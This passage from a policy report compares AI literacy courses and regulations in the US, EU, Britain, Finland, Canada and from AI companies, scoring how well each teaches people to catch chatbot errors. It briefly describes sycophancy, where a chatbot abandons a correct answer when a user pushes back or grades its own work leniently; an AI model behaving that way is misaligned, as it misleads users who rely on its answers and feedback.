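|---|---|---|
| Knowing | Shows | Warnings on most days, and the nail salon story |
| Deciding | States | The Day 7 rule on stakes, and the Day 6 list of facts to verify |
| Finding | Practises, once | The Day 6 restaurant challenge, without feedback |
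| Confirming | Practises, once | The same challenge, without feedback |
| Acting | States | Learners read that they decide when to trust, tweak or toss a result |

The marks for finding and confirming errors are generous, since both are based on one optional exercise. Acting on errors gets only the lowest mark because the restaurant challenge has learners revise the list before fact-checking it, and gives no instructions for handling an error they find.

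Knowing does not get the top mark, even though the quizzes ask about it directly, because a test with feedback has to respond to what the learner answered. Castleman and colleagues tried right and wrong answers and found that the replies were similar, if not identical. Someone who misunderstands why AI hallucinates therefore gets much the same message as someone who understands it.

### What reviewers thought

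Castleman and colleagues call the course "a useful start" toward AI literacy for all Americans. They praise its delivery by text message and its consistent emphasis on verifying outputs, which the lessons extend to AI-generated images, video and audio. They also think the message about human responsibility is among the most important in the course, and that the course's account of AI's limitations suits beginners.

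The researchers' main criticism of the quizzes is that each question has one obviously correct answer. The wrong answers to the question about hallucination are that AI likes making things up to test you and that its internet connection was slow. People could answer correctly without reading the lesson, so a high score would be weak evidence of learning. The researchers approve of the basic method, in which a question introduces an idea and the lesson then explains it, and say there is good evidence that it improves retention.

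The remedies they propose wouldn't teach people to find errors either. They suggest open-ended questions, such as what a worker can do when an employer makes everyone use AI, or how a loan applicant can find out whether AI will evaluate the application. For a follow-up course, they suggest having a language model grade the answers and adapt its replies to each learner, and adding more material on hiring, surveillance and how AI works. These are reasonable additions to a Labor Department course, but a follow-up could include all of them without showing learners a wrong answer from a chatbot.

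The researchers also found mistakes in the course itself. Day 4 tells learners they can paste in a resume or share their monthly expenses, and Day 5 presents medical symptoms as a good thing to ask about, but Day 7 tells them never to share medical records or full income details. A tool that purports to detect AI writing rated selected passages as 100% AI-generated. The researchers give that result little weight, but they suspect that separately generated lessons could explain the contradictions, which they say human oversight should have caught. In its April announcement, Arist (2026) lists "AI-powered course creation" among the things it provides for the program, but this doesn't establish who or what wrote these lessons. Each lesson makes sense alone, so a reviewer has to compare Day 4 with Day 7 to see the problem.

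A second detailed review, *Can the Department of Labor's AI Readiness Course Make America AI Ready?*, came from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find jobs. It calls the course a credible introduction for people who have never used a language model. But it objects that the advice on responsible use depends on learners already being able to spot inaccuracies, and that the course does little to teach this skill to those who lack it, who are also the people AI is most likely to mislead.

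Challenger, Gray & Christmas also point out that the course doesn't cover sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. This is a serious gap because the lessons encourage people to keep pushing back until they like the answer. A learner who objects to a correct reply may get the chatbot to change it, then take the change as proof that the objection was right.

### The case for a short first course

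The strongest argument for the course is its reach. Arist says 98% of Americans have a cell phone and that the messages work even on flip phones without an internet connection. People who are nervous about AI may be more willing to answer a text than to create an account on a learning platform, and no one has to set aside three hours. State agencies can also share the course at almost no cost, as the California Employment Development Department did in *DOL Free Artificial Intelligence Literacy Course* (2026).

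Someone who has never used a chatbot first needs to learn that it can be confidently wrong. AI literacy teachers told Michigan Public (2026) that the course is solid overall. One of them, Mike Caulfield of the University of Washington, added that there is a limit to what such a small course can do.

A week after the launch, the department's chief innovation officer reported "tremendous positive feedback" in GovCIO Media & Research's *DOL's AI-Ready Initiative Gains Early Traction with Nationwide Rollout*, but gave no figures for enrollment or for what people had learned. Arist advertises completion rates eight times those of traditional online courses, but completion rates don't measure learning. Showing that the course helps people catch model errors would require evidence like that from trials of short texts and warnings, in which researchers tested whether the material changed how often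 people accepted wrong answers.

Challenger, Gray & Christmas note that most of the daily challenges need an internet connection, and suggest sending people without one to a public library. The restaurant challenge, the only exercise in which learners check an AI's answer, also needs a connection. Learners who have only a basic phone, the people for whom the department chose text messages, therefore miss it.

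Caulfield's point about size explains why the course can't go deep, but not why it has no errors to find, because a faulty answer takes up no more room than a faulty prompt. A message could contain a two-line notice telling residents to bring photo ID and proof of address by Friday, followed by a chatbot's summary that leaves out the proof of address. Learners would reply with what was wrong, if anything, and those who missed the omission would get a reply pointing it out. The next day's summary could be correct. Learners wouldn't need an internet connection, because they could check the summary against the notice in the same message. This would make one of the 21 items a test of finding errors, though a single item is unlikely to build a habit.

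### Practice in testing outputs

Stephen Hill (2026) argues for a much larger effort in *Establishing the Colorado Applied AI Workforce Initiative*, a policy memo for the Federation of American Scientists. He writes that jobseekers and workers need more than access to a model or a vendor's course. They also need practice in choosing suitable tasks, protecting data, testing outputs and explaining where human judgment is still necessary. In his example, a county employee uses AI to find a policy and draft a notice to residents. The AI can flag missing facts and stop for approval, but the employee still has to test difficult cases, correct errors and explain the decision.

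Hill proposes a pilot for 1,000 people in Colorado, with 24 hours of teaching over six weeks. Each learner would build a small AI assistant for one workplace task and run the same cases through different AI systems and through a method without AI. They would record failures, correct them and test again. An independent assessor would score the work during a live demonstration, and learners who fell short could revise it once.

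On the yardstick, this would come close to a test with feedback for finding, confirming and acting, because learners would have to produce evidence of what went wrong and someone else would judge it. The program would also teach people to expect failures, since looking for them is part of the assignment. But Colorado hasn't tried it yet, and testing an assistant you built yourself, with approved sources and a limited job, is easier than judging a general chatbot's answers about an unfamiliar subject. Hill's conditions for expanding the pilot cover completion, follow-up, and whether graduates use AI at work, but not whether they catch more errors there.

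The memo doesn't discuss the Labor Department's course, and the two programs serve different needs. Hill's would take about 20 times as long as the department's seven ten-minute lessons and cost up to $2,800 per person, so it could never reach everyone with a phone. A short course makes sense as a first step if people can easily take a second one, but the department offers little follow-up. Challenger, Gray & Christmas found no way to continue to another lesson after Day 7. The final message lists further resources, and Castleman and colleagues report that one is an AI summit sponsored by Arist, featuring the motivational speaker Tony Robbins.

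## Government programs in the European Union, Britain, Finland and Canada

The Labor Department's framework is voluntary, but the European Union's AI Act of 2024 makes AI literacy a legal duty for organizations that develop AI or use it in their work. This duty, set out in Article 4, doesn't cover people who ask a chatbot questions at home. Article 14 deals with human oversight of high-risk systems.

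### What the AI Act requires

Article 4 of the EU AI Act applies to providers, which develop AI systems, and deployers, which use them. The original wording, reproduced in SpringLex's *Article 4 AI literacy*, required both to take measures to "ensure, to their best extent, a sufficient level of AI literacy" among their staff and anyone else operating AI on their behalf. The Act defines AI literacy loosely, as the skills and understanding that let people deploy AI in an informed way and know its opportunities, risks and possible harms. An explanatory recital adds that this can include knowing how to interpret a system's output.

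In July 2026, a set of amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI weakened the EU's AI literacy duty. The amendments entered into force on July 27, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Organizations must take measures "to support the development of AI literacy," but they do not have to "guarantee any specific level of AI literacy of any individual" (European Parliament and Council, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026).

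Employers still have to consider what their staff already know, where they will use the AI and whom it will affect, so a hospital's training should differ from a bakery's. But under the new wording, an employer could probably comply without checking whether staff had learned anything.

The European Parliament and Council say that a strict duty did not suit every organization and especially burdened small firms. That is a fair point about a bakery that uses a chatbot to write its social media posts. The old text never defined "sufficient", so the EU did not give up a tested standard, but it did remove the only words in Article 4 about what staff should be able to do after the training. The remaining duty concerns what the employer provides.

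The amended article doesn't detail how to comply, but it tells the European Commission, the EU's executive, to publish practical examples. It also tells the European Artificial Intelligence Board to recommend common objectives that take account of European competence frameworks. The article doesn't require either to cover checking outputs. The examples could still matter more than the duty itself, because a small firm with no training department is likely to copy one. An example in which clerks look for planted mistakes in AI-written summaries would be useful to such firms.

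Article 14 is more demanding, but it covers only high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or assesses claims for public benefits. Providers must supply these systems in a form that enables the people overseeing them to "remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on the output, a tendency the article calls automation bias. Overseers must also be able to understand the system's limits, detect anomalies, and interpret or override its output. Article 26 requires deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

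Three of the five steps in catching an error appear here: knowing, finding and acting. On automation bias, though, the article calls only for awareness, and a warning alone did not prepare most students in the life-support simulation for their computer aid's first silent failure.

For systems that identify people remotely, for instance by their faces, Article 14 also requires at least two competent people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border work. Two-person crews in the flight-simulator research were no better than individuals at catching the computer's mistakes, but those crews worked together. Separate checks should help more, provided that neither person knows the other's answer.

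The Omnibus did not change the wording of Article 14, but it postponed the rules for high-risk systems. Lewis Silkin describes this delay as the most consequential change. The rules will apply to stand-alone systems from December 2, 2027 and to AI built into regulated products from August 2, 2028. The EU may also limit some of the requirements, including those on oversight, for products where other EU law gives equal or better protection.

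Only the weaker article, Article 4, is in force now. Even in 2028, Article 4 alone will usually cover an office worker who asks a general chatbot to summarize a contract, however much money depends on the summary.

### Britain: six skills and a badge

Britain's program, AI Skills Boost, which the prime minister announced in June 2025, relies on courses written by companies. The UK government's *AI Skills Boost* (2026) lists 11 partners that deliver the training: Accenture, Amazon, Barclays, BT, Google, IBM, Intuit, Microsoft, Sage, Salesforce and SAS. Skills England, the government's skills agency, assessed the free courses against its own benchmark, according to Smith's *AI Skills Boost* (2026).

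Skills England's *AI foundation skills for work benchmark* (2026) is about a page long and lists six skills:

1. Writing clear instructions for AI tools.
2. Using AI tools to support routine processes and tasks.
3. Using simple software that automates work tasks.
4. Adjusting how an AI tool works to get better results.
5. Understanding the risks and consequences of using AI.
6. Analysing information using AI tools.

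Skills England mentions checking only under its sixth skill, analysing information with AI. It says people with this skill make informed decisions by checking outputs for accuracy, spotting errors, and recognising patterns and trends. Error detection is therefore one of three points under this skill, while prompting is a separate skill. The US framework, by contrast, has one area for directing AI and another for evaluating its outputs.

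The benchmark also states that clear instructions improve the accuracy of what AI provides. They often do, but users still have to find the mistakes that remain, and the benchmark doesn't describe how. It doesn't mention independent sources, set a level of performance for any of the six skills, or require courses to test them.

Anyone who completes a course covering all six skills receives a virtual badge. Skills England tells employers that the courses and badges help show that workers can use simple AI tools safely, effectively and responsibly, but finishing a course is weak evidence of that. According to Newswav's *How to sign up for the UK government's free AI courses scheme*, the 14 free modules last from 20 minutes to nine hours. If a 20-minute module covered all six skills equally, each would get a little over three minutes, and spotting errors is only part of one skill.

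The benchmark covers four of the yardstick's five steps. It includes knowing that "AI is not always accurate", deciding when to rely on AI and when to use one's own judgment, finding errors, and checking accuracy, which counts as confirming. It doesn't cover what to do with an error once someone has found it. These marks apply only to the benchmark, since a company's course can go well beyond it or cover checking in a sentence.

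The government's reasons for running the program help explain the emphasis. In its January press release, the UK government set the aim of making Britain the fastest country in the G7 to adopt AI. It also estimates that training 10 million workers could be worth more than £7.5 billion a year, a figure it calls highly uncertain. The estimate assumes that training adds 1% to average output of about £77,000 per worker, or about £770 a year. It does not separately count the cost of mistakes, and a single unnoticed error in a quotation or an invoice could cancel a worker's gain for the year.

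Beyond the free modules, the government's AI Skills Hub lists more than 590 courses, and people must create an account to see them. FE Week, a newspaper covering further education, found that many listings sent users to the providers' own platforms. Someone who wants to learn to check a chatbot's answers has to work out which of these courses teaches it.

One listed course contained the kind of mistake learners need to catch. It presented "fair use", an American rule on copying copyrighted work, without making clear that the rule is American. British law has a different rule, fair dealing. VinciWorks, which made the course, told Lovelace in *UK government is embroiled in controversy over flagship AI training hub* that it had written the material for a global audience and that the hub had used it without permission. VinciWorks has since corrected the wording. The mistake resembles many chatbot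 errors in that the statement was fluent and true in another country. A learner with no legal knowledge could have found it only by looking up British copyright law.

*The real cost of the UK's free AI training for all*, published in Tech Policy Press, objects that the training leaves out people's rights, how to negotiate the use of AI in different settings, and whether to use it at all. Most of this would not help anyone find an error in an answer. Whether to use AI at all is relevant to the deciding step, though, because some questions are most safely answered by asking a person or checking a reference book. The participants in the film experiments would have done better if they had not asked the chatbot.

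### Finland: a course from before chatbots

Elements of AI is a free course that teaches people how AI works. The University of Helsinki and Reaktor, a Finnish technology company, launched it in 2018, four years before ChatGPT. The Finnish government offered it to people across the Union during Finland's EU presidency in 2019. According to MinnaLearn and the University of Helsinki's *Elements of AI*, the course aims to show people what AI is, what it can and can't do, and how to start creating AI methods.

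The University of Helsinki's *Course description* (2018) lists six chapters: what AI is, AI problem solving, real-world AI, machine learning, neural networks and implications. By the end, students should be able to tell realistic AI from science fiction and explain basic philosophical problems such as the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation. No chapter is listed on prompting or checking a chatbot's answers. The description covers what AI can't do, so it states the "knowing" step of the yardstick, but it gets no mark for the other four steps.

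That is a low score for a course that requires much more of its students than the American text messages do. KAMK's *Elements of AI*, a Finnish university's course listing, recommends six weeks and describes multiple-choice, numerical and open-ended exercises. Digital Skills and Jobs Platform's *Elements of AI* adds that the course uses peer review. Numerical exercises have definite right answers, so they suit feedback that depends on what the learner wrote.

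The course's chapter on real-world AI also helps explain why rare errors are hard to catch. It teaches Bayes' rule, a formula for revising a probability in light of new evidence, and the base-rate fallacy, the mistake of ignoring how rare something is to begin with. Someone who has learned this can see why most suspicions about an accurate model are unfounded. Few short courses on chatbots are likely to cover this.

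It is less clear that understanding how AI works helps people notice a particular wrong answer. A student who knows that a neural network learns patterns from examples might expect it to do badly on unusual questions, which would help them decide what to check. But the student would still need to know the subject or find a source. The programming experiment found no significant benefit from AI literacy here, but it relied on self-ratings, which are weak evidence about people who have finished six chapters and passed the exercises.

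### Canada: three courses for different people

Canada's program, the National AI Literacy Initiative, is the newest. The government announced it on September 9, 2026, and is paying the Alberta Machine Intelligence Institute (Amii), a research and training institute in Edmonton, to develop and deliver three free courses. The courses are for college and university students, schoolteachers, and everyone else.

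The government's target of up to one million people counts only students (Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, *Government of Canada launches National AI Literacy Initiative*, 2026). The program should also reach more than 50,000 teachers, which Amii (2026) hopes to do by 2031. Neither source gives a target for the general public.

The public course may not have opened yet, since no news report of its opening had appeared by December 5, 2026. Amii had planned to launch it on December 4 through community organizations in urban, rural and remote areas, and to use their feedback to shape a later version open to everyone online. In November the AI minister, Evan Solomon, said the course would take about 90 minutes and be available to every Canadian in December (Nichols, 2026, *Minister says Canada's national AI literacy training will go live next month*). His account leaves out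 the stage with community groups.

Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada promises that all three courses will teach people to assess AI-generated information and to recognize bias, misinformation and loss of privacy. Neither the government nor Amii has published a syllabus for the public course showing how much of its 90 minutes goes to checking AI output, so this report does not score the course.

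More is public about the three-hour student course, which began as a ready-made module in a program supported by Google's philanthropic arm, Google.org. Amii's *AI Workforce Readiness* describes it as a package of slides, activities and assessments. In Amii's *Being AI-ready starts here*, a set of answers for students and teaching staff, the core competencies are critical evaluation and prompting, and each has its own section. Judging outputs is therefore more prominent than in the British benchmark.

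The critical evaluation section covers assessing information sources. For teaching staff, Amii links this to data integrity in science and business and to source verification in the humanities. Students should finish the course able to evaluate AI outputs critically and help a future employer reduce risks such as bias and misinformation. The lessons are not public, and the only activity that Amii's page of answers describes in any detail has students look up their institution's rules on using AI. An activity in which students look for a mistake would be just as easy to describe, but the course may include one that the page leaves out.

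The student course could also supply subject knowledge, which the other national programs lack. Member institutions get extra teaching packages for fields such as nursing, journalism and chemistry, and Amii recommends that teachers add case studies from their own disciplines. A nursing student is better able than most people to notice a wrong dose in an AI-written care plan, and a nursing lecturer can insert one deliberately and explain it afterward. Whether students get this kind of practice depends on the packages and the lecturers.

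Money limits what the basic courses can do. Nichols puts the cost of the initiative at $13 million. If it reaches a million students and 50,000 teachers, that is about $12 each, before counting anyone who takes the public course. This is too little to pay teachers to mark a million people's work, but software can check whether students found planted errors, because the course designers know where the errors are.

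### What the published documents establish

The yardstick gives these marks to the three programs with enough published detail to score.

| Step | British benchmark | Elements of AI | Canadian student course |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowing | States | States | States |
| Deciding | States | No mark | No mark |
| Finding | States | No mark | States |
| Confirming | States | No mark | States |
| Acting | No mark | No mark | No mark |

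Every mark is at the lowest level because a benchmark, a syllabus or a list of competencies can name a skill but can't demonstrate it or let anyone practise it. The marks are therefore minimums. The Canadian course could score much higher if its assessments ask students to find errors. The British courses need individual marks because each maker decides what its course covers. Elements of AI could gain the least on the last four steps, because its published description is about AI methods and their place in society.

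Canada still has the best opportunity to find out what its public course achieves, because Amii plans to collect feedback from the first community groups before opening the course to everyone. Amii could give half the people in each group a set of short chatbot answers before the course and the other half the same set afterward. Some answers would contain a planted error, and learners would have a reference sheet to check them against. If the second half accepted fewer wrong answers without rejecting more right ones, the 90-minute course would have improved their checking. If not, Amii could revise it before the open release.

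## Courses from AI companies

Governments often leave the teaching to AI companies. Google and Microsoft are among the firms that deliver Britain's free training, and Google's philanthropic arm supported the program in which Canada's student course began. The companies also offer their own courses. Google's AI Essentials, launched in April 2024, became that year's most popular new online course, with more than 900,000 people enrolled, according to Class Central's *Boost Your AI Confidence with Google's Course*. OpenAI (2025) set a goal of certifying 10 million Americans by 2030.

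### How the courses divide their time

The five modules of Google's *AI Essentials* introduce AI and cover using AI tools for everyday work, prompting, responsible use and keeping up with new developments. Google's estimates of the course's length vary, and one is under 10 hours. No module has a title about judging outputs. The closest is the module on responsible use, which Google describes as identifying AI's potential biases and avoiding harm, but looking for bias wouldn't help anyone notice an invented date. Titles are only a rough guide, though, and lessons on prompting or productivity may also have learners look critically at the replies.

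According to OpenAI's help page, its introductory course, AI Foundations, covers AI basics, writing clearer prompts, providing useful context, reviewing outputs and responsible use. Two of these five topics concern prompting and one concerns judging outputs. In the one-line course description on its website, OpenAI mentions only "the fundamentals of AI, ChatGPT, and effective prompting."

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Foundations for Teachers*, a longer course for schoolteachers, has 48 readings in seven modules and takes about five hours. Seven readings are on prompting. Another seven are on responsible use and cover student privacy, openness about using AI, and keeping a person in charge of the result. The largest module has 11 readings on ChatGPT's tools, such as image generation and voice mode.

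Anthropic's AI Fluency course teaches four skills, all beginning with D. Delegation means deciding which work to give to AI, and description means telling the AI what you want. Discernment means judging what comes back, and diligence means taking responsibility for how you use it. On Coursera, Anthropic divides the course into ten modules with 14 readings:

- an introduction and the four-skill framework (3 readings)
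- how generative AI works and where it fails (2)
- delegation (2)
- description (1)
- prompting techniques (1)
- discernment (1)
- description and discernment used together on a project (1)
- diligence (1)
- a conclusion (2), with the final assessment

The table compares the four courses, splitting Anthropic's combined reading equally between prompting and judging.

| Course | Length | What the count covers | Prompting | Judging outputs |
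|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google AI Essentials | Under 10 hours | 5 modules | 1 | 0 |
| OpenAI AI Foundations | 60–75 minutes | 5 topics | 2 | 1 |
| OpenAI ChatGPT Foundations for Teachers | 5 hours | 48 readings | 7 | Part of 7 |
| Anthropic AI Fluency | 3–4 hours | 14 readings | 2.5 | 1.5 |

All four courses give more space to prompting than to judging output. But the counts don't measure what learners do in the lessons, and a short lesson with a good exercise could teach more about errors than a long one without any.

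### What learners do under "discernment"

Anthropic divides discernment into three kinds. Product discernment means judging the output, including its accuracy. Process discernment means judging how the AI reached that output, including any logical errors or gaps. Performance discernment means judging how the AI behaved in the conversation, such as whether its style suited the user.

The lesson takes 20 minutes, including a five-minute video. In the exercise, learners return to a subject they know well and ask Claude for three explanations of one part of it, such as depth of field in photography. They decide which explanation is most accurate and look for factual errors and faulty reasoning. Then they tell Claude what is wrong with the weakest one and work with Claude to improve it.

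So learners practice discernment as well as hear about it. The subject is a sensible choice because people who know photography have some chance of noticing a false statement about it. Afterward, learners consider how someone without their knowledge would have struggled with the same explanations. This could make them more careful with subjects they don't know, which are the ones people most need to ask a chatbot about.

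The exercise has no planted mistake, however. Claude may well give three correct explanations of depth of field, and learners must still choose the weakest, so they may end up comparing style or detail. This will happen more often as models improve. Learners could finish without seeing any errors, like the students in the life-support simulation whose computer aid made no errors during training. Most of those students missed its first silent failure.

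The lesson also has no answer key, so a learner who finds one of two errors never hears about the other. It doesn't require learners to look up any claims. They discuss their judgments with Claude in the same chat, so the model they are checking also gives the feedback, which may be sycophantic.

Anthropic's lesson on prompting includes an exercise called Bad Prompt Makeover, in which learners ask Claude for poorly written prompts, improve them, and get Claude's comments on the new versions. After about five minutes they switch roles, with learners writing bad prompts for Claude to fix.

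The same game would work for answers. Learners could ask Claude for a short text with one deliberate false statement, try to find it, and then ask which one it was. Claude might also make an unintended mistake, so learners would have to look up anything they weren't sure of, which is a good habit.

The course's lesson on hallucinations is less active. Anthropic covers them in a seven-minute video on what models can and can't do, followed by two questions to think about, one about how models work and one about ethics.

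After the course, Anthropic suggests optional games, including riddles and crosswords, as further practice in discernment. Crossword players can check Claude's answers against the number of squares and the crossing letters. A report has no similar built-in check for an invented statistic, so the skill may not carry over.

### Explaining a failure

A companion course, Anthropic's *AI Capabilities and Limitations*, goes further into why models make mistakes. Its 13 lessons take 212 minutes, according to Stanford University IT's *AI Capabilities and Limitations*, a university's guide to the course. It covers four properties of models, each with a practice lesson:

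- Next-token prediction is the process by which a model writes its answer piece by piece.
- Knowledge includes the cutoff date, after which the model's training data stops.
- Working memory is the limited amount of text a model can take into account at once.
- Steerability is how closely a model follows instructions.

By the end of the course, learners should be able to name the property that caused a real AI failure and choose a fix. They also learn which kinds of claims a model is most likely to invent, so someone with little time can check those.

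A learner explaining a failure already knows that something went wrong. The lawyers who filed six nonexistent cases needed to notice the error before filing, when the cases looked real, which is a different skill from explaining afterward why the model had invented them.

### Practice on the learner's own work

OpenAI's course has people work on a task they already do every week. Learners give ChatGPT instructions and context for the task and review its output, according to Stanford University IT's *AI Foundations*. This is a good setting for finding mistakes because people usually know their weekly tasks well and care about the result. But OpenAI can't know the right answer for each learner, so a person who overlooks an error in their own meeting summary will probably finish the course without being told about it.

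A chatbot can comment on each learner's work, but it is bad at detecting its own errors. When OpenAI launched AI Foundations inside ChatGPT in December 2025, it described ChatGPT as "the tutor, the practice space, and the feedback loop." If ChatGPT gets a fact wrong in an answer, it may repeat the error when it grades the learner's review of that answer. OpenAI now limits the app that offers courses inside ChatGPT to invited businesses and educational institutions. Everyone else can take the Academy version, which ends with a separate assessment.

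That assessment has 10 to 20 questions, drawn at random from a bank of 50, and learners need 80% to pass. If the questions covered the course's five topics equally, a learner could miss every question about reviewing outputs and still pass. OpenAI says its Academy badges are not certifications.

The course for teachers gives more specific advice about sources. A developer of AI courses who took it published notes under the same name, *ChatGPT Foundations for Teachers* (2025). According to the notes, teachers learn to have ChatGPT show its sources before summarizing them, to ask for word-for-word quotations with citations, and to request conflicting evidence. They also learn to always open and skim the linked sources for important decisions.

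Opening the source is the best of these habits because it lets the reader check the answer outside the chatbot. The course also suggests asking ChatGPT to explain its reasoning, which is weaker advice. In Zhu and colleagues' study, students who saw a model's justifications were no better at judging its answers than students who saw only the answers.

### What people do in real conversations

Anthropic has also studied whether people check Claude's work in ordinary use. The AI Fluency Index (Anthropic, 2026) examined 9,830 conversations from one week on Claude.ai, the company's chatbot site. The main text dates the week to January 2026, but a footnote dates it to January 2025.

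The study began with 24 behaviors that represent skilled use in the framework behind the AI Fluency course. Eleven of them, such as stating a goal or checking a fact, are visible in a conversation. The researchers used a Claude model to classify whether each conversation showed each of the 11. The results were similar from day to day and across six languages.

Claude produced what Anthropic calls an artifact, such as a document, a program or an interactive tool, in 1,209 of the conversations. Users gave more direction and did less checking in those conversations.

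| Behavior | Difference in conversations with an artifact (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Clarifying the goal | +14.7 |
| Specifying a format | +14.5 |
| Providing examples | +13.4 |
| Refining the work over several messages | +9.7 |
| Asking the model to explain its reasoning | −3.1 |
| Checking facts | −3.7 |
| Identifying missing context | −5.2 |

When Claude made a finished product, about four fewer conversations in every 100 included a fact-check. With this many conversations, the difference is unlikely to be chance. Anthropic offers three other explanations. Polished work may look as if it needs no checking. Accuracy may matter less for some products, such as the design of an app. Or users may check the work where Anthropic can't see, by running the program or showing the document to a colleague.

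The third possibility seriously limits the whole index. Someone who doubts a legal citation and looks it up in a database has checked it properly, but the conversation doesn't show it. Asking Claude "are you sure?" does show up in the conversation, though the answer comes from the same model.

The index also doesn't record whether Claude was wrong. A user who questions sound reasoning gets the same credit as one who catches a mistake, so the index doesn't measure how well users can tell sound reasoning from errors.

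The sample probably makes users look more careful than they are. Anthropic included only conversations with several exchanges, which leaves out those in which the user accepted the first answer and left. It also warns that early Claude users may be more comfortable with AI than the general population.

Anthropic's strongest finding concerns the 85.7% of conversations in which users built on earlier replies to improve the work. In these conversations, users were 5.6 times as likely to challenge Claude's reasoning and four times as likely to notice missing context as in the others. Anthropic therefore advises people to continue the conversation and challenge anything that seems wrong.

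A longer conversation has more room for every kind of behavior, and someone who notices a problem has a reason to keep writing. Anthropic acknowledges that the link between longer conversations and critical behavior may not be causal, and it plans to study whether encouraging people to continue makes them more critical. It also advises people to stop when an output looks good and ask whether it is accurate and whether anything is missing, which is more clearly connected to catching errors.

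### Checking the work of an agent

That advice matters more when an AI works for a long time before anyone sees the result. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task in many steps, such as reading a folder of documents, comparing them and writing a report. A mistake in an early step can affect every later step without being visible in the report. If an agent takes 20 steps and has an independent 1% chance of making a mistake at each one, it will complete about 82% of its tasks without a mistake.

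OpenAI teaches people to supervise AI agents in Agents and Workflows, the third course in its main series. According to Stanford University IT's *Agents and Workflows*, learners download a sample brief about onboarding a new customer. They give an agent the context, define the output, set boundaries, review the result and improve the process. OpenAI also lists checkpoints among the things learners define. At a checkpoint, a person has fewer steps to search for a mistake and can stop it from spreading.

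The shared brief solves a problem with OpenAI's introductory course. Because everyone starts with the same documents, the course designers know what a correct result should contain, and learners can check the agent's work against the brief instead of asking the agent whether it made a mistake. OpenAI could use this setup to test whether learners notice a missing requirement or a wrong date, but its published descriptions don't mention a planted error.

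OpenAI recommends taking the other two courses before the third, and those two together take 2.25 to 2.75 hours. A person who takes only the introduction won't reach the lesson on agents. OpenAI (2026) says that after the third course, learners should be able to identify where human judgment is necessary. This is the right skill for long tasks, where nobody can reread every step.

Software developers get more demanding lessons. OpenAI's 70-minute course on evaluating AI applications teaches them to build tests from representative cases and diagnose failures, and the company's introduction to its coding agent, Codex, covers verifying changes to a program. An Anthropic course for people who build software includes a lesson called "Discernment for code." Programmers have an advantage because they can run tests, while a manager who receives an agent's market report has to choose some of its figures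 and trace them to their sources.

Google's outline for AI Essentials lists no module on agents. Anthropic's AI Fluency framework covers AI that acts on a person's behalf, but the discernment exercise uses three explanations in a chat. Learners can read these in full, whereas people reviewing an agent's work often have to choose what to read.

### How the courses score

These marks use the yardstick's five steps and four levels. They are minimums because they are based on published lessons and course descriptions, and a company's videos or assessments could raise them.

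| Course | Knowing | Deciding | Finding | Confirming | Acting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google AI Essentials | States | No mark | No mark | No mark | No mark |
| OpenAI AI Foundations | States | No mark | Practises | No mark | No mark |
| OpenAI Agents and Workflows | No mark | Practises | Practises | No mark | Practises |
| OpenAI ChatGPT Foundations for Teachers | States | States | States | States | States |
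| Anthropic AI Fluency | States | States | Practises | States | Practises |
| Anthropic AI Capabilities and Limitations | Practises | States | No mark | No mark | Practises |

Anthropic's AI Fluency course gets its mark for confirming because its framework counts checking facts as a skilled behavior. It gets its mark for deciding because one question has learners think about which signs should make them look more closely. The marks for the companion course are based on the assumption that its practice lessons have learners explain failures and choose fixes, as the course description says. OpenAI's AI Foundations gets a generous mark for finding errors, since "review" could equally mean reading for tone or for mistakes.

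None of the courses reaches the top level for finding errors. Confirming is the weakest step overall. No published exercise has learners look up a claim outside the chatbot and then find out whether their conclusion was right.

### Whether the companies' interests shape the courses

The companies sell the products they teach people to use. OpenAI writes in its announcement of the three main courses that "we view learning as part of deployment," and invites organizations to contact its sales team. It also offers a guide to launching the courses across an organization, with advice on enlisting executives. Google's *Get essential AI training and boost your productivity* advertises that employees who use generative AI report saving an average of 1.75 hours a day, and quotes a graduate who says AI Essentials saves her more than 20 hours a week.

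Checking uses up some of the time saved. An employee who saves 1.75 hours a day but spends half an hour checking the results saves 1.25 hours overall. The checking may be well worth the time, but a company that advertises time savings has little reason to emphasize it.

AI companies can lose business when their products mislead people. A firm that sends a client figures invented by a model may cancel its subscription, and embarrassing mistakes make other customers hesitate. AI companies therefore have an interest in users being careful, which fits the warnings in their courses.

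A warning, however, is the easiest way to serve that interest, because it takes one sentence and makes the user responsible for checking. An exercise with planted errors takes more work to design and shows new customers the mistakes of the company's own product. Commercial interest could therefore produce courses with many warnings and little practice in finding errors. Google's outline and OpenAI's course for teachers come close to that.

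Programs with no chatbot to sell, such as the Labor Department's text-message course, have the same gap, so a commercial motive may not explain it. Designers of short courses may leave out error-catching exercises because they are harder to write than warnings.

Although Anthropic sells Claude, its AI Fluency course gives learners more practice in judging outputs than the Labor Department's course does. Anthropic also published the finding that people check Claude's finished products less. With the same two professors, it produced *AI Fluency for Creative Work*, a five-hour course that starts from using no AI. Writers, illustrators and musicians then work out whether AI belongs in their practice, and leaving it out is one of the five outcomes the course describes.

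Commercial interest therefore explains the companies' emphasis on things like product features and hours saved better than it explains the lack of exercises in finding errors. The companies also have an advantage over most other teachers because they test their models before release and can see where the models fail. They could use that knowledge to give learners realistic errors to find, but it goes out of date quickly. Google says it updates its courses to keep them relevant, and OpenAI says its courses can change along with its models.

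## School, university and nonprofit curricula

Teachers can also give learners realistic errors to find, and a whole class can work on the same AI-written answer.

### The AILit framework for schools

On June 18, 2026, the European Commission and the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, presented AILit, a common AI literacy framework for primary and secondary schools. CodeAI, a nonprofit formerly called Code.org, supported the work. More than 2,000 people had commented on a draft, according to the launch announcement, *Empowering Learners for the Age of AI* (Rowe, 2026).

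The framework itself, the OECD and European Union's *Empowering Learners for the Age of AI* (2026), has 19 competences in four domains:

- Engage with AI (7 competences): recognizing AI, understanding how it works, and judging its outputs and effects.
- Create with AI (4): using AI to develop one's own ideas, which includes prompting.
- Manage AI (4): deciding which work to give to AI and monitoring the result.
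- Shape AI (4): examining how AI systems work and proposing improvements.

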